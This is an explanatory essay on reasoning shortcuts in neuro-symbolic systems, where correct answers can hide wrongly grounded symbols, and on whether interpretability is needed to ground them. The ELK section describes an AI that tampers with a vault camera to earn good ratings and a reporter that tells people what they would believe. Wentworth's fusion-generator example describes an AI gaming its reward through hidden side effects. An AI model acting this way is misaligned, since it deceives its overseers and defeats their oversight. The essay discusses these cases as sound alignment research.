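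The number of maps that give perfect answers grows quickly as symbols are added. If we add a symbol for green lights and require one before the car may go, only one of the eight combinations means "go" and the other seven mean "stop". If the data covered all eight, 7⁷ = 823,543 maps would give perfect answers. Missing data also increase the number. In the two-symbol case, if no training scene contains both a pedestrian and a red light, the extractor can map such scenes to any of the four combinations, and the number of maps rises from 27 to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

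Counting by hand soon becomes impractical. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces countrss, a program that translates the question into a logical formula and counts the solutions, using an approximation for larger tasks. It needs only the rules and a description of which combinations the data contain, so developers can find out whether a task leaves its symbols ambiguous before they train or inspect a network.

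All the main types of neuro-symbolic system have the same deterministic shortcuts, because they all follow the same rules once they are certain of the symbols. Changing the way a system reasons therefore doesn't remove them. He and Li (2025), in *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning*, reached a closely related result by translating each task into a constraint satisfaction problem, a list of requirements that a solution must meet all at once. A system can learn the intended symbols if and only if that problem has exactly one solution. If there are several, the expected error in the symbols, given enough data, depends on how much the solutions disagree. The amount of disagreement seems more useful than the number of solutions for deciding whether to worry, since a hundred groundings that differ only over traffic cones may matter less than two that differ over pedestrians.

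### Confident mistakes

An extractor could also be unsure. On seeing a pedestrian, it might give half its probability to "pedestrian only" and half to "red light only". The car would still stop every time. We would usually prefer this extractor to one that is confidently wrong, because its uncertainty is a warning that training hasn't settled what the symbols mean.

But many systems predict each symbol independently, so they can't represent certainty that at least one of two symbols is present together with doubt about which. If "pedestrian" and "red light" each have a probability of 0.5, independence implies a probability of 0.25 that neither is present, so the car goes with a probability of 0.25. Maximum likelihood training penalises this when the correct answer is to stop. The car is certain to stop only if the system gives at least one of the symbols a probability of 1, and the answers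 don't determine which one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) summarises a general result from 2025 that the independence assumption prevents models from correctly representing uncertainty about combinations of concepts, which makes their shortcuts harder to notice. So a high probability for "pedestrian" is weak evidence that there is a pedestrian if the system learned the symbol only from answers.

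### Why a low error rate on answers sets no limit

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* that even very accurate answers do not, in general, limit how wrong the symbols can be.

Their proof uses a quantity called knowledge complexity, which measures how much the rules and the answers reveal about the symbols. For each answer in the data, count the combinations of symbols that the rules exclude, then take the average. With the OR rule, the answer "go" excludes three of the four combinations and "stop" excludes only one. If a proportion *q* of the scenes are clear, the knowledge complexity is

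3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

With XOR, either answer excludes two combinations, so the complexity is always 2. OR therefore reveals more than XOR if more than half of the scenes are clear, and less if fewer are.

The highest possible value is one less than the number of combinations, or 3 in these examples. A task reaches it only if every answer in the data is consistent with exactly one combination. XOR never reaches it, and OR reaches it only if *q* = 1, which means the car never has to stop.

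Yang and colleagues compare two kinds of error. The label risk is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the system assigns to the correct answer. The concept risk is the same average for the correct combination of symbols. According to the theorem, if the knowledge complexity is below its maximum and the extractor can be any function, then some extractor has a label risk of zero and an arbitrarily large concept risk.

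An extractor for the driving rule can give correct answers while getting the symbols wrong. Whenever there is a pedestrian and no red light, it could give a tiny probability ε to "pedestrian only" and the rest to "red light only". Both mean "stop", so the answer is certain and correct. The penalty for the symbols is −log ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

Even rare errors can make the risk infinite, since −log *p* is infinite for any mistake made with complete certainty. One type of scene misread this way is enough, even if it makes up a millionth of the data. The error rate on symbols, however, cannot exceed 100%, and with the OR rule the symbols are always right about clear roads. The theorem does rule out any general formula for calculating a limit on a system's error on symbols from its error on answers. Yang and colleagues prove finite limits for extractors that meet certain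 restrictions, such as having learned from annotated symbols first.

### What happens in practice

The theorems show that training on answers can end in a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues tested whether it does in three neuro-symbolic systems. DeepProbLog computes the probability of each answer with probabilistic logic, as in the formula above. The Semantic Loss adds a penalty during training if the network's symbols and answers contradict the rules. Logic Tensor Networks translate the rules into fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true.

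The first experiment used complete training data. In an XOR task with three bits, each answer follows from four combinations, so the theorem allows 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps. The researchers trained each of the three systems repeatedly until they had 30 versions of it with nearly perfect scores, and every version had learned a shortcut. Errors in reading images can't explain this, since the networks received the true bits as input, not pictures. On MNIST-Addition, with every pair of digits in the training data, shortcuts appeared in 96.7% of the versions for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. The shortcut rates in both tasks fell to zero after the researchers changed the networks so that each symbol could depend only on its own bit or digit.

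That change was not enough when the data were incomplete. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, the training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. The table gives F1 scores for this task and two others. F1 scores run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a system finds most instances of a category with few false alarms.

| Task | System | Score on answers | Score on symbols |
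|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, 16 of 100 pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Sums, 16 of 100 pairs | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Sums, 16 of 100 pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Sums, three pairs | Semantic Loss | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Products, the same three pairs | Semantic Loss | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, symbols learned from annotations | DeepProbLog | 64.8 | 60.3 |

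A network that guessed digits at random would be right about one time in ten. A score below 1 suggests that the networks had learned to tell the digits apart but consistently gave them the wrong names. The training data allow this because even and odd digits can be swapped without changing any of the sums.

The driving results come from BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images with four possible actions and 21 yes-or-no symbols. DeepProbLog guarantees that its actions comply with the traffic rules it has been given. When it learned from actions alone, it predicted actions better than when its extractor had learned from annotated symbols, but it predicted symbols much worse. For some actions, it predicted a single combination of symbols whatever the scene contained.

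These figures are less clear-cut than the ones for digits. The theorems are about perfect scores, so they don't strictly apply to an answer score of 71.4. Some of the errors also don't come from shortcuts, because even the extractor that learned from annotations scored only 60.3. The gap of about 21 points between the two extractors is therefore a better estimate of the points lost by learning from actions alone than the distance from 39.4 to 100.

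Yang and colleagues ran DeepProbLog on the same driving data and measured plain accuracy. It got 69.0% of the actions and 57.7% of the symbols right. Another method, abductive learning, did better on both, with 75.2% and 77.0%. It works backwards from the correct action to a combination of symbols that would explain it, and trains the extractor on that combination, without any human annotations. So the amount of damage depends on the method, even though the possible shortcuts are the same. (Accuracy is a lenient measure for symbols that are absent from most scenes, since a network can score well by leaving them off.)

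Their experiments with digits show that correct grounding can depend heavily on chance. They made six training sets of 30,000 pairs each, with the knowledge complexity falling from the first to the sixth. On the first set, networks trained with the Semantic Loss classified 33.8% of the digits correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 25.3 percentage points between runs. On the sixth, the average was 8.9%. The simplest form of abductive learning averaged 62.6% on the fourth set, with a standard deviation of 43.5 points. Because accuracy must lie between 0 and 100%, a spread that large means that some runs classified most digits correctly and others very few. A developer who got good symbols from one run would therefore have little reason to expect them from the next.

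Bortolotti and colleagues collected tasks like these into a benchmark suite, rsbench, because few existing datasets had known shortcuts. In one task, the system is given images of coloured shapes and must determine whether they follow the same pattern. It can mistake shape for colour whenever either is enough to give the right answer. Another task uses artificial traffic scenes, which let researchers generate unfamiliar situations where swapped symbols cause visible errors. Bortolotti and colleagues also tested networks without explicit rules, and concluded that good concepts are "a far-from-solved problem" for both purely neural and neuro-symbolic models.

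### How far the theorems reach

The counts assume that the extractor can learn any map from facts to symbols, and no real network is that flexible. Some of the 15 shortcuts for XOR require the symbol for one bit to depend on the other bit, which can't happen if the extractor reads each bit separately. If it also uses the same network for both bits, the only shortcut left is the one that turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0.

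A network doesn't need much flexibility to exchange "pedestrian" and "red light". If a network grounds both symbols correctly from a single image, swapping the connections to its two output units produces the exchange. The network keeps the same size and structure, and the task it performs is no harder. A limit on the network's general complexity therefore can't exclude the exchange while allowing the correct grounding. To do so, the limit would have to treat the two symbols differently, which requires some information about which is which.

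For the same reason, I wouldn't expect size alone to solve the problem. Larger networks come closer to the flexibility that the theorems assume. They usually also learn from a lot of other data, which might help them attach the right names, but *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* cites work from 2025 in which foundation models, very large networks trained on broad collections of data, got even basic concepts wrong. Those mistakes aren't necessarily reasoning shortcuts, but they show that a large model's use of a word is not by itself a reliable standard for what the word means.

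The theorems show what can happen, not what must happen. Although 26 of 27 maps are shortcuts, training won't necessarily end in a shortcut 26 times out of 27, because the count doesn't show which maps a training procedure tends to find. In the experiments, training often finds the wrong maps, but researchers chose or built most of the tasks because they allow shortcuts. According to the overview, it is difficult to say how common the problem is in real applications.

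The theory is too optimistic in assuming that the rules are correct, that the designers have listed the right symbols, and that each image determines the facts about it. It also assumes that variation in everything else in the image, such as lighting or handwriting, doesn't affect the answer. A network that uses "pedestrian" for any upright object near the kerb may have learned a different kind of shortcut, relying on an irrelevant feature that happens to accompany the right one in the training data. Marconato and colleagues mention networks that relied on watermarks, backgrounds and text printed on X-ray scans. Such failures can occur even if the count of reasoning shortcuts is zero.

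The results therefore establish only that correct answers don't show that the symbols are correctly grounded when several combinations of symbols lead to the same answer. No amount of further data of the same kind will change that. Wentworth's broader complaint also covered training on annotated symbols.

We can adapt the counting theorem to that case. Suppose annotators have labelled scenes with only a pedestrian, only a red light, or neither, but no scene with both. A network with a perfect score must label the first three combinations correctly, but it could label the fourth in any of four ways, three of them wrong. A real network that had learned to recognise each thing separately would probably recognise both together, but the annotations don't guarantee it. The reason for expecting it has to come from what we know about the network or how it learns.

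## The argument that someone must pick out the right internal structures

Wentworth thinks that knowledge of a network's internals is indispensable for grounding its symbols robustly. He never wrote the argument out in full, but his comments to Krueger and his earlier posts suggest these steps:

1. Training underdetermines what a symbol means, because several groundings fit the same training data.
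2. Networks that agree on the training data can disagree later, on new inputs or in new tasks.
3. For robust grounding, someone or something must therefore attach the symbol to the right structure inside the network, one that keeps tracking the intended thing when conditions change. (Contested)
4. To attach the symbol to that structure, someone must know what the network's structures stand for. (Contested)

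It follows that robust grounding requires interpretability in the broad sense. The results on reasoning shortcuts support steps 1 and 2, at least for systems that learn from their final answers. But those results concern only which symbols are active for which scenes, and don't show what it takes to get the right ones.

Step 3 is nearly trivial if "the right structure" means whatever in the network responds to pedestrians in all conditions, since a symbol that always comes on for pedestrians must depend on something that does. The claim is much stronger if "the right structure" means a distinct structure for pedestrians that the network already contains and that must then be connected to the symbol. Wentworth writes of picking structures to "hook" symbols up to, which suggests the stronger claim. That claim fits a network that first learned about the world through some other task, such as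 predicting video. It fits an ordinary concept extractor less well, because training on annotated images builds the structure and connects it to the symbol at the same time.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth's main reason for expecting the connection to go wrong is in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), a post about how an AI could learn what people value. He models a person as a textbook decision-maker who has a causal model of the world and chooses the action with the highest expected utility,

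E[u(X)]

where X stands for the variables in the person's model and u for how much the person values each state of those variables. Most of the variables are latent. Our eyes receive light, and from it we infer trees, cars and other people. Our values concern the things we infer, so we want other people to be happy, and it wouldn't be enough for them to look happy to us.

In a comment on the post, Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to etch our names on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. If someone removed the plaque just before launch, we might never find out, but we still wouldn't have got what we wanted.

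The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another model of it, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "corresponds" means. Some variables have no counterpart. For example, a person may care about the happiness of ghosts, which probably don't exist. Other variables seem to have one. Examining one tree tells us something about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice the pattern we call "tree". An AI that adopts the person's own model may predict badly, but the things the person cares about may not be defined in a better model.

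"Pedestrian" is also a latent variable, because the camera records only pixels and the engineer infers from them that a person is there. A small example shows how a network could predict the pixels as well as she does without representing "pedestrian" as a variable.

Suppose the only data are clips of upright shapes at the kerb, filmed from too far away to tell people from posts. In each clip, the shape either enters the road or stays put. The engineer models this with a latent variable whose values are "pedestrian" and "post". In her model, 40% of the shapes are pedestrians, half of the pedestrians enter the road, and posts never do. The network has learned a different latent variable, with values we can call "mover" and "stayer". In its model, 20% of the shapes are movers, which always enter the road, and the rest are stayers, which never do.

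| Model | Calculation | Probability that a shape enters the road |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.2 |
| Network's | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.2 |

The models make the same prediction, so more clips of this kind can't provide evidence for one over the other. But if the designers attach the symbol "pedestrian" to "mover", the symbol will miss the half of pedestrians who wait at the kerb. Attaching it to "stayer" would be worse, because only a quarter of stayers are pedestrians (0.2 out of 0.8). No other function of the network's variable will pick out pedestrians either, because the variable doesn't distinguish a waiting pedestrian from a post.

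The models' predictions can also diverge later. If the city installs a crossing signal and 90% of pedestrians now step out, the engineer changes one number and predicts 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The network has no variable for the share of pedestrians who step out, so it will keep predicting 0.2 until someone retrains it.

Real footage contains far more detail than these clips, and a network that has to predict all of it is more likely to learn to distinguish people from posts. Still, the example reveals a gap in the argument. Inspecting this network could show that it has no structure for pedestrians. That would be useful to know, but the engineers would then have nothing to attach the symbol to and would have to change the data or the training. Wentworth allows for such cases in a reply to one commenter, where he says that a general method for finding correspondences probably exists, provided that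 it can report an error when there is no counterpart, as with ghosts.

### Retargeting the search

Wentworth describes what he would do with the right structure in an earlier post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Its proposal, "just retarget the search", relies on two assumptions. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world itself favours certain concepts, so that different learners tend to arrive at the same ones. The other is that a capable AI contains a general-purpose search process, a part that takes a goal as input and looks for ways to achieve it. Given good interpretability tools, developers would then:

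- find the AI's internal concept for the thing they want it to pursue, such as what the user intends;
- find the search process;
- rewire the search process so that this concept is its goal.

Wentworth told Krueger that this was an instance of the neuro-symbolic plan they were discussing, especially if people write the search algorithm themselves. In that version, the concept is the only thing they have to find. For example, engineers might write a planner that searches for routes that keep the car away from pedestrians, and connect "pedestrian" to a structure in a network that had learned about streets by predicting video.

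Interpretability is necessary for this plan, because the plan begins with someone identifying a concept inside the network. Wentworth may have meant only this when he called it a necessary step. But that doesn't show that every plan for grounding symbols has such a step.

Wentworth lists several weaknesses himself. Developers would probably have to build the target from the AI's internal concepts, since they may not find it ready-made, and repeat the retargeting during training. They would still have to choose the right target, and he doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence. Either assumption could also be false. One commenter doubted that the systems we care about would contain this kind of search process, since search is slower than specialised rules of thumb. Another gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose shortcuts all serve winning and would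 be useless if its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible.

For symbols, the more serious difficulty is that the network's concepts may change after someone has identified them. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* suggests making retargeting part of every training step, for instance by including the desired search target in the reward. The concepts that matter would then stay close to what the training rewards. However, the designers would first need a good specification of the target, which they usually lack.

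### Two reporters that agree in training

A year after Wentworth's post on pointers, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, described a closely related problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). ARC's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor receives video from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out actions whose predicted video is rated highly. Some actions earn a high rating because they tamper with the camera, so the video shows a diamond that is no longer there.

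If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because of the tampering, its internal states must contain information about the tampering. The obvious way to extract this information is to add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Developers can train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and then hope that it also answers correctly in harder cases.

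Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator works out the answer from the predictor's own variables. If the predictor represents what is at each position (x, y, z), the translator can find the position of the diamond and check whether it lies inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

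| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | No | No | Yes |
| A robber takes it and fakes the video undetectably | No | Yes | No |

Training can't include undetectable fakes, since nobody could label them reliably. In all other cases, people's beliefs are true, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. If the labelers make occasional mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument also apply here, but unlike with reasoning shortcuts, the training labels are correct answers to the question that matters.

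Collecting harder examples, the most natural remedy, would solve only part of the problem. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that would fool other people, and label the result truthfully. A simulator of an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. But a better simulator that checks for every trick a human could think of would get them right and still miss tampering that relies on physics unknown to humans.

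Christiano and colleagues next suppose that AI assistants extend human knowledge as far as the budget allows. The predictor could still have learned facts in training that neither people nor their assistants had discovered. They also consider having people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, but object that this model might have no variable for "diamond", which is the same difficulty as with movers and stayers.

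Changing the training objective has had a similar problem. In its *ELK prize results*, ARC considers rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict, or more sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using that state to generate random numbers, then using those numbers to choose among the possible worlds that fit the video.

These counterexamples show that training on easy cases isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show how often it fails. ARC deliberately works with worst cases, and rejects a training strategy if it would fail in any plausible situation, however unlikely. ARC therefore doesn't have to show that training usually finds the human simulator, and the 2021 report says only that it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would find.

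The problem supports step 3 of Wentworth's argument, since the direct translator is better because it draws on the right internal variables. But ARC is looking for a training strategy that produces the direct translator. If it found one, training would attach the question about the diamond to the right variables without anyone needing to know which ones they were. Step 4 would then be false, even though the reporter itself reads the network's internal states.

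Inspecting the predictor may not avoid these problems. Christiano and colleagues discuss the possibility that people who examined a good predictive model for long enough would recognise how its parts correspond to familiar things, and that the right correspondence might be obvious once they found it. They aren't satisfied with this, because they want to say how anyone would recognise that a correspondence was correct. Without such a criterion, a search for the right correspondence could end with the human simulator again.

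*Two challenges for ELK* adds that it is hard to tell a model's beliefs from its other representations. The vault's predictor might have one variable for whether the diamond is there and another for whether a guard watching the screen would think so. In ordinary cases the two have the same value, so an interpreter who checked them only against ordinary footage could pick the wrong one, as training could for the same reason.

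### An argument that interpretability would be enough

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* is more optimistic. It argues that we could align an AI with what we want if we could see and edit everything in its model of the world, even if its plans and goals remained opaque. Developers could train the AI to pursue the right concept, keep only the world model and train a new decision-making part to use it, or write a search algorithm over the world model by hand. According to the post, this would solve both the pointers problem and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

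The post gives two main reasons for thinking that such tools are possible. The natural abstraction hypothesis implies that people could recognise the AI's concepts. And since many parts of the AI have to read the world model, its contents should have a consistent format, so researchers could decode them all at once instead of one concept at a time.

The post also reports evidence against this. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model talked about the tower as if it were there but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. According to the post, a unified world model may appear only in more capable systems, or present systems may have one in a form nobody has recognised yet.

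Even if all of this is right, it doesn't support Wentworth's claim that interpretability is necessary. It shows only that complete knowledge of a network's world model would be enough to ground its symbols robustly. A good training method or extensive testing might also be enough, and the post doesn't argue otherwise.

### Other ways of pointing

In the discussion under *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth challenges step 4 more directly. A commenter had suggested that an advanced AI would understand English very well, so people could identify the right variables just by describing them. Wentworth replied that understanding isn't enough. An AI whose training rewards it for getting him to press a button might know exactly what he means when he asks for a fusion power generator, and still give him a design with side effects that he wouldn't notice until after pressing the button. For the AI to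 do what people mean, he wrote, people must either know which of its variables match their meaning or have "some other way" of pointing to those variables.

The commenter then imagined four aliens who don't yet share our values. One obeys any command it understands, and another learns from rewards. The third would acquire our values only through brain surgery, and the fourth only after thousands of years of selective breeding. Wentworth answered that they all involve essentially the same problem:

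- With commands, the words have to specify everything that the alien wouldn't guess for itself.
- With rewards, the examples have to reward the right thing in every relevant respect. Breeding is much the same, except that the alien starts out less inclined towards the right answer.
- With surgery, the surgeon has to find the neurons for the right concept and make sure that the match is robust.

Only the surgeon needs to know what the alien's internal structures stand for. So by Wentworth's own account, knowing the variables is one of several ways of pointing, and step 4 is too strong as a claim about what is possible.

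He could still defend a weaker version of the argument. The other ways work only if the commands or examples rule out every other meaning, and the results on reasoning shortcuts show that ordinary training data can leave many open. If the training data for large networks always left too many open, inspection would be the only practical option. But this is the practical claim in Reading 4, and it needs evidence about how well the alternatives work. Neither the pointers problem nor the two reporters provide that evidence.

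### The argument from the brain

Another commenter on the same post asked whether the human reward system rewards the right thing in every relevant respect, given that people do acquire values. Wentworth replied that whatever values we want a system to end up with still have to match what we want in every relevant respect. The question is a good one, though, because the brain seems to attach drives to concepts without anybody inspecting it.

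Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed how this might happen. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised in 2025), he divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world from scratch during a person's life. The steering subsystem, made up of the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits specified by the genes. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls this picture a "remarkable synthesis", but it remains a theory.

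Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that implies she thinks you're stupid. It stings, presumably because an innate circuit makes people want others to like and admire them. But the genes can't specify which neurons will represent Rita, politics or her remark, because you learned about them all after birth. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. The learned model is a huge unlabelled data structure, and the innate circuits have to respond to the right parts of it.

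His simplest illustration is imprinting in geese. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, goslings become attached to a conspicuous object they see and follow it around. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector responds to anything that looks roughly like a mother. Its signal trains a second circuit to respond to whatever the gosling's learned model represents at that moment. When the period ends, this training stops permanently, and the second circuit makes the gosling want to stay close to whatever it learned to recognise. The drive is now tied to a learned concept, although neither the gosling nor anyone else knows which neurons represent it.

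Byrnes offers this as practice for thinking about such circuits, and says he hasn't read the literature deeply enough to know whether it is correct. He also doesn't present it as an argument against interpretability. But if something like it is true, step 4 is false as a general claim, because a process can attach a drive to the right structure without any interpreter.

The resulting grounding may not be robust, however. In nature, goslings almost always imprint on their mother, but without her they have imprinted on other animals, and even on boots and boxes. The mechanism therefore succeeds very often in the conditions that shaped it and fails in unfamiliar ones, much like a pedestrian detector that works only in the city where its developers collected the images.

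The attachment may not last, either. One reader noted that the gosling's learned model keeps changing, so a circuit that stopped learning after 16 hours could become less accurate. Byrnes wasn't sure this would be a problem, but doubted it could be solved directly if it was, because by then there is no independent signal of what is correct. The circuit could treat every confident recognition as certain and learn from it, which might keep it responding to the real mother or lead it to respond to patterns in noise. Another reader answered that mother geese hardly change in appearance. That may be enough for a goose, but people in the street vary a great deal in appearance.

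Human social instincts are a better case for robustness. An insulting text message can hurt, though our distant ancestors never received one. Byrnes suggests that when we watch someone get punched in the stomach, our learned model enters a state that overlaps with the one for being punched ourselves, so the innate circuits can detect what another person is feeling without a separate detector for each situation. A signal like this would carry over to new situations much better than a rough visual template. But it isn't fully dependable. Byrnes notes that the desire for admiration seems almost absent in some psychopaths, and one of his readers thought that puppies and baby rabbits easily fool our sense of who our children are.

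In the March 2025 revision, Byrnes says that he has made good progress on explaining these instincts but that much work remains. He wants to find out how the brain actually solves its grounding problem, since so far he can only describe how it might.

Even a complete explanation would not give the engineers of a driving system the confidence they need, in advance, that it will work. Evolution required no such confidence, because many goslings hatched and those that followed the wrong object were less likely to survive. Engineers can copy part of this process by building many networks and rejecting the ones that fail, but their confidence in the networks they keep will then depend on how good their tests are.

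## Securing grounding through the design of training

The first alternative that Krueger offered Wentworth was a principled understanding of how to train systems that ground symbols as intended. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to “cars and elephants”)*, he described a broader choice between engineering and reverse engineering. Reverse engineers try to understand deep learning systems that are advanced but poorly understood. Engineers start with what Russell calls "well-founded AI", which is understood but less capable, and try to make it more capable. Krueger thought that reverse engineering was better for competitiveness and engineering was better for safety, and that researchers could pursue both.

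A commenter under his original post argued for engineering by comparing a deep network to a program that an amateur has tweaked until it passes every test. Such a program may fail spectacularly on an input that the tests left out. Software engineers who need provable safety write a new program that they can check, rather than try to prove that the old one is safe.

Krueger wasn't sure whether it is easier to start by reverse engineering networks or by designing well-founded systems, and suspected that both approaches face the same difficulty. One argument he considered for reverse engineering is that recognising a good solution may be easier than producing one, much as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it. But this assumes that people can reliably recognise a good account of a network. He also expected critics to say that nobody understands well-founded systems any better,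 and didn't feel equipped to evaluate this objection "beyond extremely simple cases". The theory of reasoning shortcuts now provides some cases that are simple enough to evaluate.

### When correct answers are enough

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, proved that under certain conditions the answers settle what the symbols mean. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives a version of their theorem for systems with fixed rules. It assumes that each image determines the facts and that the facts determine the answer through the rules. If the task has no deterministic shortcuts and the inference layer is "extremal", then every system that reaches maximum likelihood has

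α(g) = g

so its extractor agrees with the correct one, *f*\*, on essentially every image that the training data could contain.

Extremality is needed because the count of shortcuts covers only deterministic maps, and some extractors split their probability between combinations of concepts. On seeing a pedestrian, an extractor might give 0.7 to "pedestrian only" and 0.3 to "clear road". With probabilistic rules, the car then stops with a probability of 0.7, so this extractor scores worse than one that gives "pedestrian only" a probability of 1. If the inference layer instead used only the most probable combination and returned the resulting answer with certainty, the extractor could put 0.3 on wrong combinations for every image and still get a perfect score.

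An extremal layer never rewards this. If two combinations *c* and *c*′ imply different answers, a mixture of them always leaves the favoured answer with less probability than the more decisive combination would give on its own. For every λ strictly between 0 and 1,

max β(λc + (1 − λ)c′) < max(max β(c), max β(c′))

where max β(...) is the highest probability that the layer gives to any answer. DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss meet this condition, and Logic Tensor Networks meet it with suitable fuzzy operators. A hedging extractor with a perfect score must then put all its probability on combinations that give the right answer, so it is a blend of deterministic maps that each score perfectly. If the correct grounding is the only such map, there is nothing to blend it with.

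If the extractor can learn any map, the number of shortcuts is zero only when every combination of facts occurs in training and each leads to a different answer. The overview gives an example with two yes-or-no symbols and the rule *Y* = 2*C*₁ + *C*₂, which produces 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four combinations. But an answer that identifies the combination is a set of symbol annotations written as one number, so the designers haven't avoided any annotation work. The theorem becomes useful when they also restrict what the extractor can learn.

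### Reading each part separately

One restriction is to have a single network read each part of the input on its own. Suppose the input is two images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The network can then treat the images in only four consistent ways:

| What the network reports | Its readings of (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1) | XOR, which should be 0, 1, 0 | Sum, which should be 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true bit | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
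| The opposite bit | (1,1), (1,0), (0,0) | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Always 0 | (0,0), (0,0), (0,0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always 1 | (1,1), (1,1), (1,1) | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |

For XOR, the only remaining shortcut is the bit flip. The sum has no shortcuts, so a network that always gets the sum right must be reading the bits correctly. Developers who trained on XOR would need one more piece of information, such as a label on a single image.

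Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, found the general condition. A rule that combines *k* symbols of the same kind is *k*-unambiguous if giving it the same value *k* times produces a different result for each value. For two bits, the sum meets this condition because 0 + 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 2, but XOR doesn't because it gives 0 in both cases. The sum of two ordinary digits also meets it, since doubling different digits gives different results, so the full MNIST-Addition task has no shortcuts for a network that reads each digit separately.

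The condition also limits how wrong the symbols can be when the answers aren't perfect. Suppose the network misreads a proportion *e* of 0s as 1s, and each training example combines two images picked at random. Among the examples that contain two 0s, the network misreads both in a proportion *e*² of cases and reports a sum of 2. Those mistakes are visible in the answers, so the error rate on answers is at least some constant times *e*². Turning this around and allowing for *k* symbols gives the bound

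error on symbols ≤ constant × (error on answers)^(1/k)

which holds as the error on answers approaches zero. If the rule is ambiguous, there is no such bound, and a network can get every answer right and every symbol wrong, as the bit flip does. Yang and colleagues' finding that accurate answers set no general limit on the concept risk is consistent with this, because their theorem lets the extractor be any function.

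The bound weakens quickly as the rule combines more symbols. With two symbols, reducing the bound by a factor of 10 requires reducing the error on answers by a factor of 100. With ten symbols, the error on answers must fall by a factor of 10 billion. The number of training examples the theorem requires grows similarly, roughly as 1/ε^k for k symbols and a symbol error of ε.

The bound also applies to the average error, which can hide a badly grounded symbol. The overview describes an example from Tsamoura and colleagues (2025) in which a network learns to read digits from pairs labelled only with the larger digit. The rule is unambiguous, since the larger of two equal digits is that digit. But if the digits are random, the label is 9 for 19% of pairs and 0 for only 1%, so the network learns to recognise 9s more easily than 0s. For the same reason, designers of a self-driving car would want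 a separate limit on the error for "pedestrian".

Whether this approach works for driving depends on which symbols share a network. Suppose a car has a left and a right camera, one detector that reads each camera's image separately, and the rule "stop if either camera shows a pedestrian". The same OR rule allowed 26 shortcuts when its inputs were "pedestrian" and "red light", but here it allows none. The car must go when both sides are clear, so the detector must not report a pedestrian on an empty road. The car must stop when only one side has a pedestrian, so the detector must report pedestrians when they are there. "Pedestrian" and "red light", however, are different symbols that the network reads from the same image. Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover them, and the network can still swap the two.

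### Checking a task before training

Designers can use the counting program countrss to check in advance whether a task leaves its symbols ambiguous. The program represents each possible map from facts to symbol values as a grid of zeros and ones, then estimates how many grids give perfect answers. Designers choose the estimate's margin of error and the probability that it falls within that margin.

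Listing the maps would be infeasible. The 21 symbols of the dashcam task BDD-OIA allow 2²¹ = 2,097,152 combinations, and the number of unrestricted maps between these combinations has about 13 million digits. Even countrss is feasible only under the assumption that the extractor processes each object separately. A network that processes the whole image at once may therefore be able to learn shortcuts that the program left out, even when the count is zero.

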